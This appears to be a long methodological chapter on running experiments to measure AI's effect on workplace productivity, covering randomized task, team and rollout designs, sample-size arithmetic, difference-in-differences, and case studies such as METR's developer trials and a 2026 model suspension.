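### Why the follow-up failed

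METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out tasks largely on their own. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI changed the time per task by −18% for those ten (interval −38% to +9%) and by the −4% mentioned earlier for the 47 new recruits. Both intervals include zero, but the data had a more serious problem than imprecision. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call them an unreliable signal of AI's effect on these developers.

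Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. These percentages count developers, not tasks, so the amount of work held back is unknown. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take on tedious work, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

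Unfinished tasks also skewed the results. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose someone working without AI finishes nine tasks in an hour each but gives up on a tenth task that would have taken six hours. The average time without AI then appears to be one hour instead of 1.5, which makes the tool look less useful. This was a minor problem in the first trial, which had seven unfinished tasks in the group without AI and six in the group with AI.

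Agents also made tasks hard to time. If a developer starts an agent, does other work for an hour and then spends ten minutes checking the result, the task takes 70 minutes of elapsed time but little more than ten minutes of the developer's attention. A firm that wants to measure labour costs should tell people to record minutes of attention, and a firm that cares about deadlines should also record elapsed time.

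Based mainly on conversations with developers, METR believes they gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It regards the trial as very weak evidence for the size of the change. Even if developers had submitted every task, the trial would have measured speed, not value, which METR asked about separately in a survey.

### The arithmetic of withheld tasks

If 100 tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts 40 of them to 15 minutes each but makes no difference to the other 60, doing them all with AI takes 60 + 40 × ¼ = 70 hours instead of 100, a 30% reduction.

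Now suppose staff withhold half of the 40 tasks from the trial. The remaining 80 tasks take 80 hours without AI and 65 hours with it (60 + 20 × ¼), so the measured saving will be 15 / 80, or 19%.

| Share of the 40 tasks withheld | Saving the trial finds |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A quarter | 25% |
| Half | 19% |
| Three-quarters | 11% |
| All | 0% |

A larger trial would only make the firm more confident in the wrong number.

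These figures compare total hours. METR's regression instead averages proportional changes. In this example, it would give a saving of about 43% with all the tasks and 29% with half of the 40 withheld. Both overstate the total hours saved, because the regression gives large cuts more weight. If AI helps enormously with some tasks and not at all with others, the firm should report the ratio of total times next to the regression.

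If staff log the tasks they hold back and estimate how long each would take by hand, the organization can calculate a range for the saving across all tasks. In the example, staff would report 20 withheld hours, and the trial found a saving of 15 hours on the other 80. If AI saves between none and all of the withheld hours, the saving on the full 100 is between 15% and 35%, which includes the true 30%. The range is as wide as the share of hours withheld, so it is informative only when that share is small.

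METR had no such log. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of the problem in the tasks developers did submit. The saving was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. If the withheld tasks resembled those with the higher expected savings, the trial understated the gain. TFD also made a rough allowance for missing tasks and developers, which raised the estimated saving to 20%. This assumes that half are missing and gives half the weight to the developer with the largest estimated gain, so the figure is best read as a deliberately generous guess.

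An employer has remedies that METR lacked. It can draw tasks straight from a shared queue, such as support tickets, before anyone can choose which ones to include. It can also forbid AI on fewer than half of the tasks. With 200 tasks, forbidding it on 40 instead of 100 makes the confidence interval only 25% wider and is much easier for workers to accept. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

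### Giving everyone the same task

In a *fixed-task* trial, the researchers choose the task, so nobody can withhold it. Everyone gets the same assignment, and a random draw decides who may use AI for it. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, recruited 500 people online, spread four tasks across them, and randomly gave some of them access to a model from early 2025. AI graders then marked every answer against a rubric written for that task.

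This design needs more people because someone who has done a task once already knows the answer, so they can't redo it to compare their work with and without AI. A firm can partly get around this by using two tasks of similar difficulty. Half the staff do the first task with AI and the second without, and the other half do the reverse.

The choice of task can largely determine the result. In the early Copilot experiment that found a 55.8% time saving, programmers built a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code that AI models learned from. A policy office would have the same problem if it assigned a briefing on a well-known subject whose facts are all on the internet. It could instead use a real request from last year, with the original files, provided that no participant had worked on it.

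### Comparing two models

By late 2026 it had become hard to find people willing to do a long technical task without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. The pilot randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They then had eight hours of active human time to minimize the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training.

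People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

speedup = 8 / 4.4 = 1.8

This ratio compares how long the two groups took to reach the same result, so it doesn't show how much better the final result was. Suppose the script originally took 100 minutes to run, and the Opus group got it down to 50. The Fable group would have reached 50 minutes after 4.4 hours, but if further improvements were hard to find, it might have ended the day at 45. Fable would then be 1.8 times as fast at reaching the 50-minute mark, but its final script would take only 10% less time to run. Choosing a different target could also have changed the speedup.

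A firm can use a comparison like this to decide whether to pay for an upgrade, as long as it considers how much of its work resembles the task. If work like this fills a tenth of someone's week, a speedup of 1.8 frees about 4.4% of the week. The pilot covered a single task, and a computer can measure its result exactly, which is rarely true of briefings or customer complaints. Exact measurement lets an agent try one change after another and keep what works.

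The pilot doesn't measure AI's total effect. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would be with no AI, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the early-2025 tools slowed METR's first developers, Fable 5 makes them only 1.5 times as fast. The pilot's data fit both cases equally well. The firm could repeat the trial with each new model and multiply the ratios, but to calculate a total effect it would still need one comparison with no AI, on the same kind of task.

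### Choosing a design

- *Randomize everyday tasks* if staff do many separate pieces of work, each taking minutes or hours, and will accept doing some by hand. Support tickets and small software fixes suit this well.
- *Set a fixed task* if staff would hold back the work that AI helps most, or if their usual tasks differ too much to compare. The firm will need realistic assignments, more participants, and graders who don't know who used AI.
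- *Compare two models* if hardly anyone will work without AI, or if the decision is only about which model to buy.
- *Randomize people or teams instead* if tasks run into one another, if staff supervise several agents at once, or if the main benefit may come from taking on different work.

A two-week pilot will usually show whether the first option is workable. The firm should count the hours that staff withheld and the tasks they left unfinished in each group. If staff withhold a tenth of their hours, the result is uncertain by ten percentage points before random error. That is too much for a firm that expects AI to save 5% of its time, but may be acceptable for one that expects 40%.

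## Randomizing people and teams

Randomizing single tasks works badly when AI changes how people plan their week or what they pass to colleagues. An organization can instead randomize which people or teams get the tool, or when they start using it. Everyone then works as usual for weeks or months, some with the tool and some without, so the comparison includes any change in which tasks they take on. This kind of trial needs many more people than one that randomizes tasks.

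### Drawing the lots

1. *Choose the unit.* Draw individuals if they mostly work alone, teams if colleagues share work, and sites if a whole office shares its customers. If everyone will get the tool in the end, draw start dates.
2. *Write down what the control group keeps.* One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers already had automatic code completion before Copilot. "Without AI" might mean a search engine and a spell-checker but no chat assistant, and the result is then the gain over those.
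3. *Collect several months of records* on everyone's output before the draw.
4. *Draw within similar groups.* Sort people by department, seniority, past output and experience with AI, and let a computer pick half of each group.
5. *Record AI use in both groups* in the same way, including other tools and the version of each.
6. *Set an end date,* and tell the control group when it will get the tool.
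7. *Compare the groups as drawn,* which gives the effect of access.

Randomizing within groups of similar people or teams matters most in small trials. When the consulting firm Accenture randomly chose which of 320 developers would get access, those chosen had been making 3.64 commits a week before the trial, against 2.56 for the rest. Comparing developers with their own earlier records removes such lasting differences, but grouping them by past output before randomizing would have made so large a gap unlikely.

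Departments matter because people who work together tend to adopt a tool together. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment, Dillon and colleagues found that workers' firms accounted for 26% of the variation in how often they used the assistant, while their earlier work patterns accounted for only 12%. Usage may vary similarly between departments within one organization.

How long the control group can fairly wait depends on whether the firm could give everyone the tool now. When licences are scarce, a lottery is at least as fair as letting managers choose, and nobody loses anything they would otherwise have had. When the firm could afford the tool for everyone, a wait of a few months is easier to defend than a year. In either case, managers should not hold the control group to targets based on what colleagues achieve with AI. Someone outside the project should be able to stop the trial if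 the tool causes harm. But the firm shouldn't stop as soon as the gain looks significant, because it would then tend to stop when chance has inflated the result, and so overstate the effect.

### How many people it takes

A common rule of thumb for a trial with two equal groups is:

people needed in each group = 16 / d²

An experiment needs about 16 / *d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, where *d* is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach significance plus 0.84 to do so 80% of the time. With *n* people in each group, the standard error is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so *n* must be 2 × 2.8² / *d*².

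Suppose the standard deviation of output is half its mean, and the firm wants to detect a 5% gain. Then *d* is 5% / 50% = 0.1, and the trial needs 16 / 0.01 = 1,600 people in each group. Detecting a 2.5% gain would take four times as many people.

Records of output from before the rollout reduce the number of people the firm needs, much as time estimates do in a trial of tasks. If people's earlier and later output have a correlation of 0.7, the firm needs 1,600 × (1 − 0.7²), or about 820, people per group.

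Drawing teams raises the number, because people in the same team tend to have similar results. Statisticians measure this with the within-team correlation, the share of the variance that lies between teams. For teams of ten with a correlation of 0.05, and no earlier records:

1,600 × (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05) = 1,600 × 1.45 = 2,320 people per group

| Trial to detect a 5% gain | People per group |
|---|---|
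| Individuals, with earlier records | 820 |
| Individuals, without earlier records | 1,600 |
| Teams of 10, without earlier records | 2,320 |
| Offices of 50, without earlier records | 5,520 |
| Individuals, without earlier records, if only half of those offered the tool use it and only users gain 5% | 6,400 |

The 5,520 people would be in about 110 offices. A company with two offices can't run this kind of trial, because any difference between them might have existed anyway.

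A firm with 500 employees can more usefully solve the rule for the smallest effect it can reliably detect. With 250 people in each group, that is 4 / √250, or 0.25 standard deviations, which in this example is a gain of about 13%, or 9% with earlier records. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median had 110 participants. A study with two groups of 55 can reliably detect only an effect of at least about 0.54 standard deviations, which here would be a 27% gain. A study of that size may be large enough for a test task that AI transforms, but everyday work rarely changes so much.

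Some outcomes are far noisier than this. Developers in an experiment at Microsoft completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. Detecting a 5% gain from a single week of data would take about 19,000 developers in each group. Using months of data and earlier records reduces the number of developers needed.

Detecting a difference in AI's effect between two groups of staff, such as new and experienced, takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. At Microsoft, the estimated gain in pull requests was 39% for developers with shorter tenure and 13% for those with longer tenure, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out equal gains.

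### A lottery for scarce licences

Dillon and colleagues studied enough people to get precise answers. Microsoft limited each of the 66 firms to 300 licences during the assistant's early rollout. Each firm agreed to assign at least 50 of its licences by lottery among at least twice as many workers. The firms started between September 2023 and April 2024, and the researchers followed each one for up to 24 weeks, so the results describe the assistant in its first year.

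Before the trial, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email, with a standard deviation of 6.8 hours between workers. Access to AI cut that time by 1.3 hours, or 0.19 standard deviations. One large firm could have detected an effect of that size with about 450 people in each group. The trial had 7,137 workers and at least four months of earlier records, so its confidence interval was narrow, from 0.9 to 1.7 hours. Access also gave people 1.4 more hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour.

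The effects on documents were harder to estimate precisely because fewer than half of the participants used Word regularly. Before the trial, documents with several contributors took an average of 288 hours from first edit to completion, counting nights and weekends. Access cut this by about 42 hours. The researchers found no such change for documents with one author, and no clear change in how many documents people finished.

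Dillon and colleagues had records only from Microsoft's programs. Ten firms held most of their video meetings on other software, so the researchers had to exclude those firms from the analysis of meetings. Before randomizing, a firm should check that its records cover most of the work it wants to measure.

### When colleagues share work

Randomizing individuals assumes that one person's use of AI doesn't affect anyone else's output. Suppose AI raises its users' output by 6%, and they share prompts and drafts that raise the output of colleagues in the control group by 2%. The measured gain will be only about 4%. If the users instead send those colleagues so much extra material to review that the control group's output falls by 2%, the measured gain will be about 8%, with about 2 percentage points coming from the control group's loss.

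Randomizing whole teams keeps most of these spillovers inside one group. It is worth the extra people it requires when staff share a queue, review one another's work or sit close enough to swap tips. The teams should be based on who works together, which may not match the organization chart. A firm can also combine the two methods. Microsoft randomized 616 of its developers individually and another 1,130 in teams averaging 6.2 members.

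Customers can carry effects between groups too. If an agent with AI solves a customer's problem on Monday, an agent without AI may find that customer easier to sell to on Friday. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, registered a trial that avoided this at a large technology firm. The firm randomly assigned its thousands of sales and support employees to treatment or control, so that every employee a customer spoke to was in the same group. The treatment group got AI tools from 2024–2025, including assistants that listen to calls and suggest what to say. The control group worked without them for several quarters, until the firm gave them to everyone.

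Bloom and Moore plan to study sales, staff learning and departures, and whether customers' own businesses do better, but have not yet published results. They registered the trial in May 2026, after the comparison had run and the firm had analyzed sales itself, so the registration can't show that they chose the outcomes before seeing data. The firm's analysts run the researchers' code and pass on only group results, a practice worth copying because no employee's record leaves the company.

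A tool may also be more useful when coworkers have it. Dillon and colleagues tested this by comparing workers who had many licensed coworkers with workers who had few. Access saved the first group 1.4 hours of email a week and the second 1.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But even in the first group, an average of only 37% of close coworkers had a licence.

A firm can directly test the effect of wider access by randomizing the *share* of each team that gets the tool. Suppose it has 90 teams. Thirty get no licences, 30 get licences for a randomly chosen half of their members, and 30 get licences for everyone.

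- Comparing unlicensed members of the half-licensed teams with people in teams that have no licences measures the spillover.
- Comparing licensed people in half-licensed and fully licensed teams measures what they gain from colleagues having the tool.
- Comparing fully licensed teams with teams that have no licences measures the effect of a complete rollout.

### AI and a human colleague

Organizations may also want to know whether AI can stand in for a colleague. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble by randomly assigning participants to work alone or in a pair, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day on a real product problem from their own business unit, and several independent evaluators judged each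 proposal. The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, according to a One Useful Thing blog post also titled *The Cybernetic Teammate*, so it tested the AI models of that time.

The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in June 2026, covers 791 professionals. People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. AI mainly improved the ideas people generated, not their choice among them.

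Testing both individuals and pairs let the company compare the gain from AI with the gain from adding a second person. However, the pairs were formed for a single day of early-stage work. An established team also carries out its plans, catches mistakes and trains new members, so the result doesn't justify cutting a department in half. A firm planning a similar trial should count each pair as one observation, because its two members produce a single proposal.

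### Random start dates

An organization can turn a phased rollout into an experiment by randomizing the order in which teams get the tool. Every team still gets it eventually.

Suppose a firm has 40 teams and picks ten at random to start using the tool each month. In the first month, it can compare ten teams that have the tool with 30 still waiting. In the second month the split is 20 and 20, and in the third it is 30 and 10. In the fourth month every team has the tool and the comparison ends. Because the firm compares teams within the same month, a busy season or a price rise affects both groups. The control group should include only teams that are still waiting, because teams that started earlier may still be improving, which would make the gain for later starters look too small.

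If the first and last groups start using the AI too close together in time, the result will be very imprecise, as happened in one of the three experiments in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. All three tested GitHub Copilot in 2022–2023, when it suggested code as people typed but could not carry out tasks on its own.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed electronics manufacturer |
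|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Unit of the draw | Individuals and teams | Individuals | Start dates of teams |
| Gain in pull requests among users | 27% | 18% | 54% |
| Standard error, in points | 12.9 | 18.7 | 42.6 |
| Weight in the combined estimate | 64% | 30% | 6% |

The combined estimate of 26% weights each experiment in proportion to 1 / (standard error)². The manufacturer had more developers than the other two companies together, but it gave all of them access within about six weeks. Its estimate has a confidence interval from −30% to 138%, so it gets almost no weight.

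Slow uptake can waste time in the same way. Only 8.5% of Microsoft's treatment group signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company ended the trial early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. The two groups' use of the tool differed much for only about two of the trial's about eight months. Training and reminders should therefore come at the start.

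Because uptake was low, the 26% is also a poor measure of the value of offering licences. Before the control groups got the tool, the combined effect of access at Microsoft and Accenture was a 4.7% rise in pull requests, with an interval from about −2% to 12%.

### AI use in the control group

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* that some of the control group in the Microsoft 365 experiment obtained Copilot licences, and that most participants could also use other AI tools such as ChatGPT. The experiment therefore measured what Copilot added to the other tools people were using.

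A trial is much less precise when some of the control group uses AI and some of the treatment group doesn't. Suppose using AI raises output by 5%, and 70% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use it. The effect of access is then only 2%. If the standard deviation of output is 50% of the average, that effect is 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 16 / 0.04² = 10,000 people per group, compared with 1,600 for a 5% effect.

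To keep the control group from using AI, the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested blocking AI websites, lending control staff restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and monitoring use. They also suggested an amnesty that lets people admit after the trial, without penalty, that they used AI. The amnesty is probably the most useful of these in an office, where anyone can get around a blocked website with a phone. Bonuses for high output give the control group a reason to cheat.

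It is better to keep everyone in the analysis, including the people who broke the rules, and estimate the effect of AI use from the recorded difference in use between the groups. Removing the rule-breakers, as some experts would, would bring back a selection effect, because people who find a way to use AI are probably keener than average and the treatment group still contains people like them.

### Tools that change during the trial

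One expert told Paskov and colleagues that while the team was planning a study, a model had started refusing more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

If the whole treatment group gets an update to the AI tool on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result covers more than one version of the tool. If only some of the group gets the update, differences between people or offices may reflect different versions. For a trial of a few weeks, it makes sense for the firm to ask the supplier to keep one version available. In a six-month trial, that version may be out of date before the results arrive, so it is more useful to let the tool update for everyone, log the dates and report the effect month by month.

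If the gain rises from 3% in the first month to 6% in the fourth, people may have become more skilled or an update may have improved the model. Random start dates help to separate the two, because in the fourth month the firm can compare teams that have just started with teams that have three months' practice, all using the same version. The free tools used by the control group may also improve, so the measured effect can shrink even while the firm's own tool gets better.

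### People who drop out

Staff leave, change jobs or stop taking part, sometimes for reasons connected with the tool. Suppose the best tenth of the control group, who produce 50% more than average, quit because they can't have AI. The control group's average output falls to (1 − 0.1 × 1.5) / 0.9, or about 94% of what it was. A tool with no effect would then appear to raise output by about 6%.

The firm can use routine work records to keep people in the analysis if they only stop answering surveys or attending meetings. If people leave the organization, the firm should report how many left from each group and how productive they had been. Bloom and Moore treat departures as a separate outcome because average sales can rise when weaker staff leave, even if no one gets better at the job.

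Losing people equally from both groups doesn't bias the comparison in this way, but it can still ruin a trial. Accenture abandoned an earlier Copilot experiment in 2023 after layoffs removed 42% of the participants, in similar proportions from each group. The researchers analysed the 204 developers who remained and estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Records of Copilot use were also incomplete, so they left this experiment out of their main result. Including it would lower the combined estimate from 26% to 21%. A firm should report its abandoned trials too, since reporting only the successful ones may make AI's effect look better than it is.

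### When nobody will work without AI

Staff who would refuse to give up AI may still accept waiting a few weeks for a better version. When a new model comes out, the firm can give it to a random half of its staff immediately and to the other half a month later. It should randomize again for each upgrade so that the same people don't always wait, and it should never delay security fixes.

Randomizing access to an upgrade measures its effect on ordinary work, including any change in the tasks people choose. But the effect may be too small to detect without a large trial. If an upgrade adds 2% to output and the standard deviation is half the mean, the trial needs 10,000 people per group, or 5,100 if it also uses records of their earlier output. A firm with 500 employees could combine results from trials of several upgrades. If each of five trials supplied about as much information as the first,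 the smallest average gain the firm could reliably detect would fall from 9% to about 4%.

To learn what AI as a whole contributes, the firm has to take it away from some people, and it can pay them to agree. Suppose it offers $400 to anyone willing to enter a draw, and 120 of its 200 office staff accept. A computer picks 60 of them at random to work without AI for two weeks. The firm pays all 120, because paying only those who lose AI might make them work harder or feel they owe the firm a particular result.

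The 80 people who refuse probably depend on AI the most. If AI raises output by 10% for those who accept and 30% for those who refuse, the true average is 18%, but the trial will measure 10%. Offering larger payments to a random half of the staff would help show how serious this error is. If the larger payment brings in more people and the measured gain rises, the people who still refuse probably gain even more.

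Participants may also put off the tasks that AI does best until they get it back. This would lower output during the two weeks and raise it afterwards, so the firm should keep measuring output for several weeks after the tool returns. Even then, the experiment measures the short-term effect of losing AI, which may differ from the gain from adopting it. People may have forgotten how they used to do the work, or built spreadsheets and procedures that nobody can run without AI. The effect of losing AI is the right thing to measure if the firm wants to know how badly a long outage would hurt.

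## Using rollouts and interruptions that were not randomized

Many organizations roll out an AI tool without randomizing who gets it first. Some staff usually get it later than others, or lose it for a while, for reasons that have little to do with their ability or enthusiasm. When this happens, the organization can estimate the tool's effect from records it already has.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

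Suppose a company gives its support agents in Manila an AI assistant in March, while its agents in Leeds have to wait. The table shows how many problems an average agent solves per hour.

| | January–February | March–April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manila (tool from March) | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| Leeds (no tool yet) | 1.7 | 1.8 | +0.1 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

Comparing the two offices in March–April would credit the tool with 0.6, although half of that gap was there before. Comparing Manila with its own past would give 0.4, although Leeds improved by 0.1 without the tool. A *difference-in-differences* subtracts one change from the other:

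effect = (2.4 − 2.0) − (1.8 − 1.7) = 0.3, or 15% of Manila's earlier output

This assumes that Manila would also have improved by 0.1 without the tool, which statisticians call the *parallel trends* assumption. The offices can differ in productivity, but without the tool their productivity would have to change at the same pace. That pace can be measured as an amount or a percentage, and the choice affects the answer. Leeds improved by about 6%, and if Manila would also have improved by that percentage without the tool, the effect is 0.28 instead of 0.3. The two answers differ more when the groups start further apart, so it is best to compare groups with similar output.

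Without a comparison group, a firm can blame the tool for a change that also happened where the tool wasn't used. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers, before and after coding agents arrived in their projects, with 228 developers in projects without agents. In both groups, code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. From the first group alone, a firm might have concluded that the agents made reviewers complacent.

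Nobody can prove that the trends would have stayed parallel, but a firm can look for signs that they wouldn't have.

*Earlier trends.* If Manila had already been gaining 0.1 on Leeds every two months, about a third of the measured effect would probably have happened anyway. The firm needs at least several months of earlier records to check for such a trend.

The firm can check its analysis with a placebo date, by pretending that the rollout happened earlier and running the same analysis, which should find no effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that Microsoft engineers who took up either of two command-line coding agents in early January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The engineers had chosen to adopt, so the researchers built a comparison from the records of colleagues who used neither agent. With a false start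 date in October 2025, the estimated effect was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. This makes it unlikely that adopters had already diverged much from the comparison before January, but they could still have happened to start busier projects that month.

An outcome the tool should not affect can help show whether something else changed at the same time. If the assistant works only in written chats, for example, the number of phone calls the same agents handle per hour should change little. If calls speed up as much as chats do, something else has probably changed, although agents may also be applying what they learned from the tool to their calls.

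### When teams start at different dates

Most rollouts have many start dates. The usual analysis is two-way fixed effects, a regression that gives each team its own baseline and each month its own shift, and attributes what is left to the tool. Its estimate can be badly wrong when the tool's effect grows with practice.

Suppose a team's output would stay at 100 without the tool, and the tool raises it by 5 in the first month and by 15 in the second.

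| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (tool from month 2) | 100 | 105 | 115 |
| Team B (tool from month 3) | 100 | 100 | 105 |

In month 2, Team A gains 5 and Team B gains nothing, so the comparison correctly gives +5. In month 3, Team B gets the tool and gains 5. But the regression now uses Team A as the control group, and Team A gains 10 because it is still improving, so that comparison gives −5. The regression averages the two comparisons, which gives an estimated effect of zero.

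The correction is to compare each team only with teams that don't have the tool yet, and then average the results. *Two-stage differences in differences* (Gardner, 2022) does this in two steps. It first estimates each team's normal output and each month's normal shift, using only records from before teams got the tool. It then uses those estimates to predict what teams with the tool would have produced without it, and averages the differences between their actual and predicted output.

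No correction can help once every team has the tool. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) explains that these methods need an untreated group for each period they measure. In the example, the methods can recover only the +5 from month 2. If a Team C had stayed at 100 without the tool, the firm could have found all three effects (5, 15 and 5), which average 8.3. To measure the effect after six months, a firm therefore has to keep some teams without the tool for six months.

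*Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) suggests leaving out the later months to see whether the estimate changes. Here, leaving out month 3 moves it from 0 to 5. The simple regression is still useful because it is less noisy than the corrected methods, as *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) points out. A firm could reasonably run both and trust the corrected estimate if the two differ by more than their margins of error. Athey and Imbens (2018) show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that if the start dates are drawn at random, the standard estimate is unbiased for a weighted average of the effects, though perhaps not the average the firm had in mind. Staggered dates also complicate comparisons between whole companies, such as Chen and Stratton's (2026) study of 718 software firms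 in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*.

### A rollout in customer support

The best-known study of this kind, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), covers 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. The AI assistant used a version of OpenAI's GPT models to suggest replies during chats. Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT was released.

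A limited licence budget and a shortage of trainers determined who got the tool and when. Each agent first needed a three-hour training session, which only two people could give. Managers spread each team over different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. As a result, people doing the same job in the same team got the tool in different months.

Agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour, while agents who never got it solved 1.7. That is a gap of 47%, but much of it was not the tool's doing:

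| Comparison | Apparent gain per hour |
|---|---|
| Agents with the tool against agents who never got it | 0.8 |
| The same agents before and after | 0.5 |
| Difference-in-differences, allowing for each agent's own level and experience | 0.3 |

The agents who got the tool had already been solving 2.0 problems an hour, and agents without it also improved slowly as they gained experience. The final estimate of 0.3 is a gain of 15%. (The figure of 14% that people often quote comes from a 2023 version of the study.)

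The gain was about 30% for less experienced and less skilled agents. It ranged from 36% for the least skilled fifth to zero for the most skilled fifth, whose customers were also slightly less satisfied. This pattern can arise by chance, because people who have just had a bad few months tend to recover anyway, but a check for such a rebound found no strong evidence of one.

Managers chose who went first, so they may have favoured agents who were about to improve. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's own start date with the date when the first person in their team got the tool, because a manager's view of one agent is less likely to influence that date. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 problems an hour. Methods that correct for staggered start dates also mostly gave larger effects than the simple regression. These checks make it unlikely that selection explains the 15%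 gain, but the true gain may have been considerably larger.

### What happened when the tool broke

The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much load it could take. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to see how agents worked without its suggestions.

With the AI tool working, agents finished chats about 10–15% faster than before they had it. During outages, they were still about 15–25% faster than before. The gain during outages was small for agents who had used the tool for one month and larger for those who had used it for three. It appeared among agents who had followed many of the tool's suggestions from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. This pattern suggests that agents learned from the suggestions they tried. *The Economics of Generative AI*, an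 article from the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats it as evidence that the tool did not deskill the workforce.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The outage estimates are noisy, and they suggest that agents worked faster without the tool than with it, which would be odd. The researchers suspect that different kinds of chats came in during outages. They also had no record of whether individual chats solved the problem, so they could not distinguish an agent who had learned from one who gave quicker but worse answers.

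The outages also show that losing a tool does not simply reverse the effect of getting it. If staff keep what they learned from the tool, comparing outage hours with normal hours will understate how much it has helped them. A manager who made that comparison here would have concluded that the assistant was useless or even slowed people down.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A much larger interruption came in 2026. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, an export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic disabled it for every customer to comply, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, and access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

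Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to test whether developers finish more work with a stronger model. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The outcome was the *merge rate*, the share of public pull requests merged within seven days.

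Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. As a placebo test, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the suspension. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the difference should have been close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. This is compatible with zero, but it is larger in absolute size than the estimated effect of access.

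Developers didn't use Fable 5 for all their work when it was available. They named it in 82% of their pull requests before the suspension, 1% during it and 27% afterwards, so use was about 54 points higher on average when they had the model. Dividing the effect of availability by 0.54 gives an effect of use of about 2.7 points (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

Hua also looked at developers who switched to a newer Claude model during 2026. Across five upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, pull requests merged per week rose 2.4% compared with developers who didn't switch (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work, probably because developers mostly give agents tasks that the older models can already do.

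### An outcome with no room to rise

The suspension was close to ideal as an event to study because it came from outside, without warning, and affected every user on the same day, but the outcome measured is a problem.

Before Fable 5 came out, the 297 developers were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. Only 7.3 points were left to gain, and with use up by 54 points, a model that never failed could have added only about:

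7.3 × 0.54 = 3.9 points

The interval implies a standard error of about 1.45 points. The smallest effect a study can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.1 points here. So the study could not reliably have detected the effect of even a perfect model. A model that halved the failures would have added about 2 points, which the study would usually have missed.

A merge is also weak evidence of the quality of the work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request was merged within half an hour. The merge rate would be the same if Fable 5 wrote better code, or wrote the same code in a third of the time.

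The periods with access were also unusual. The first lasted three days, while people were trying out a new model. The second included a national holiday, a limit on how much subscribers could use Fable 5, and the first weeks of another new model. The main analysis covers only pull requests whose descriptions name the model, which are about 1% of those developers make with Claude Code.

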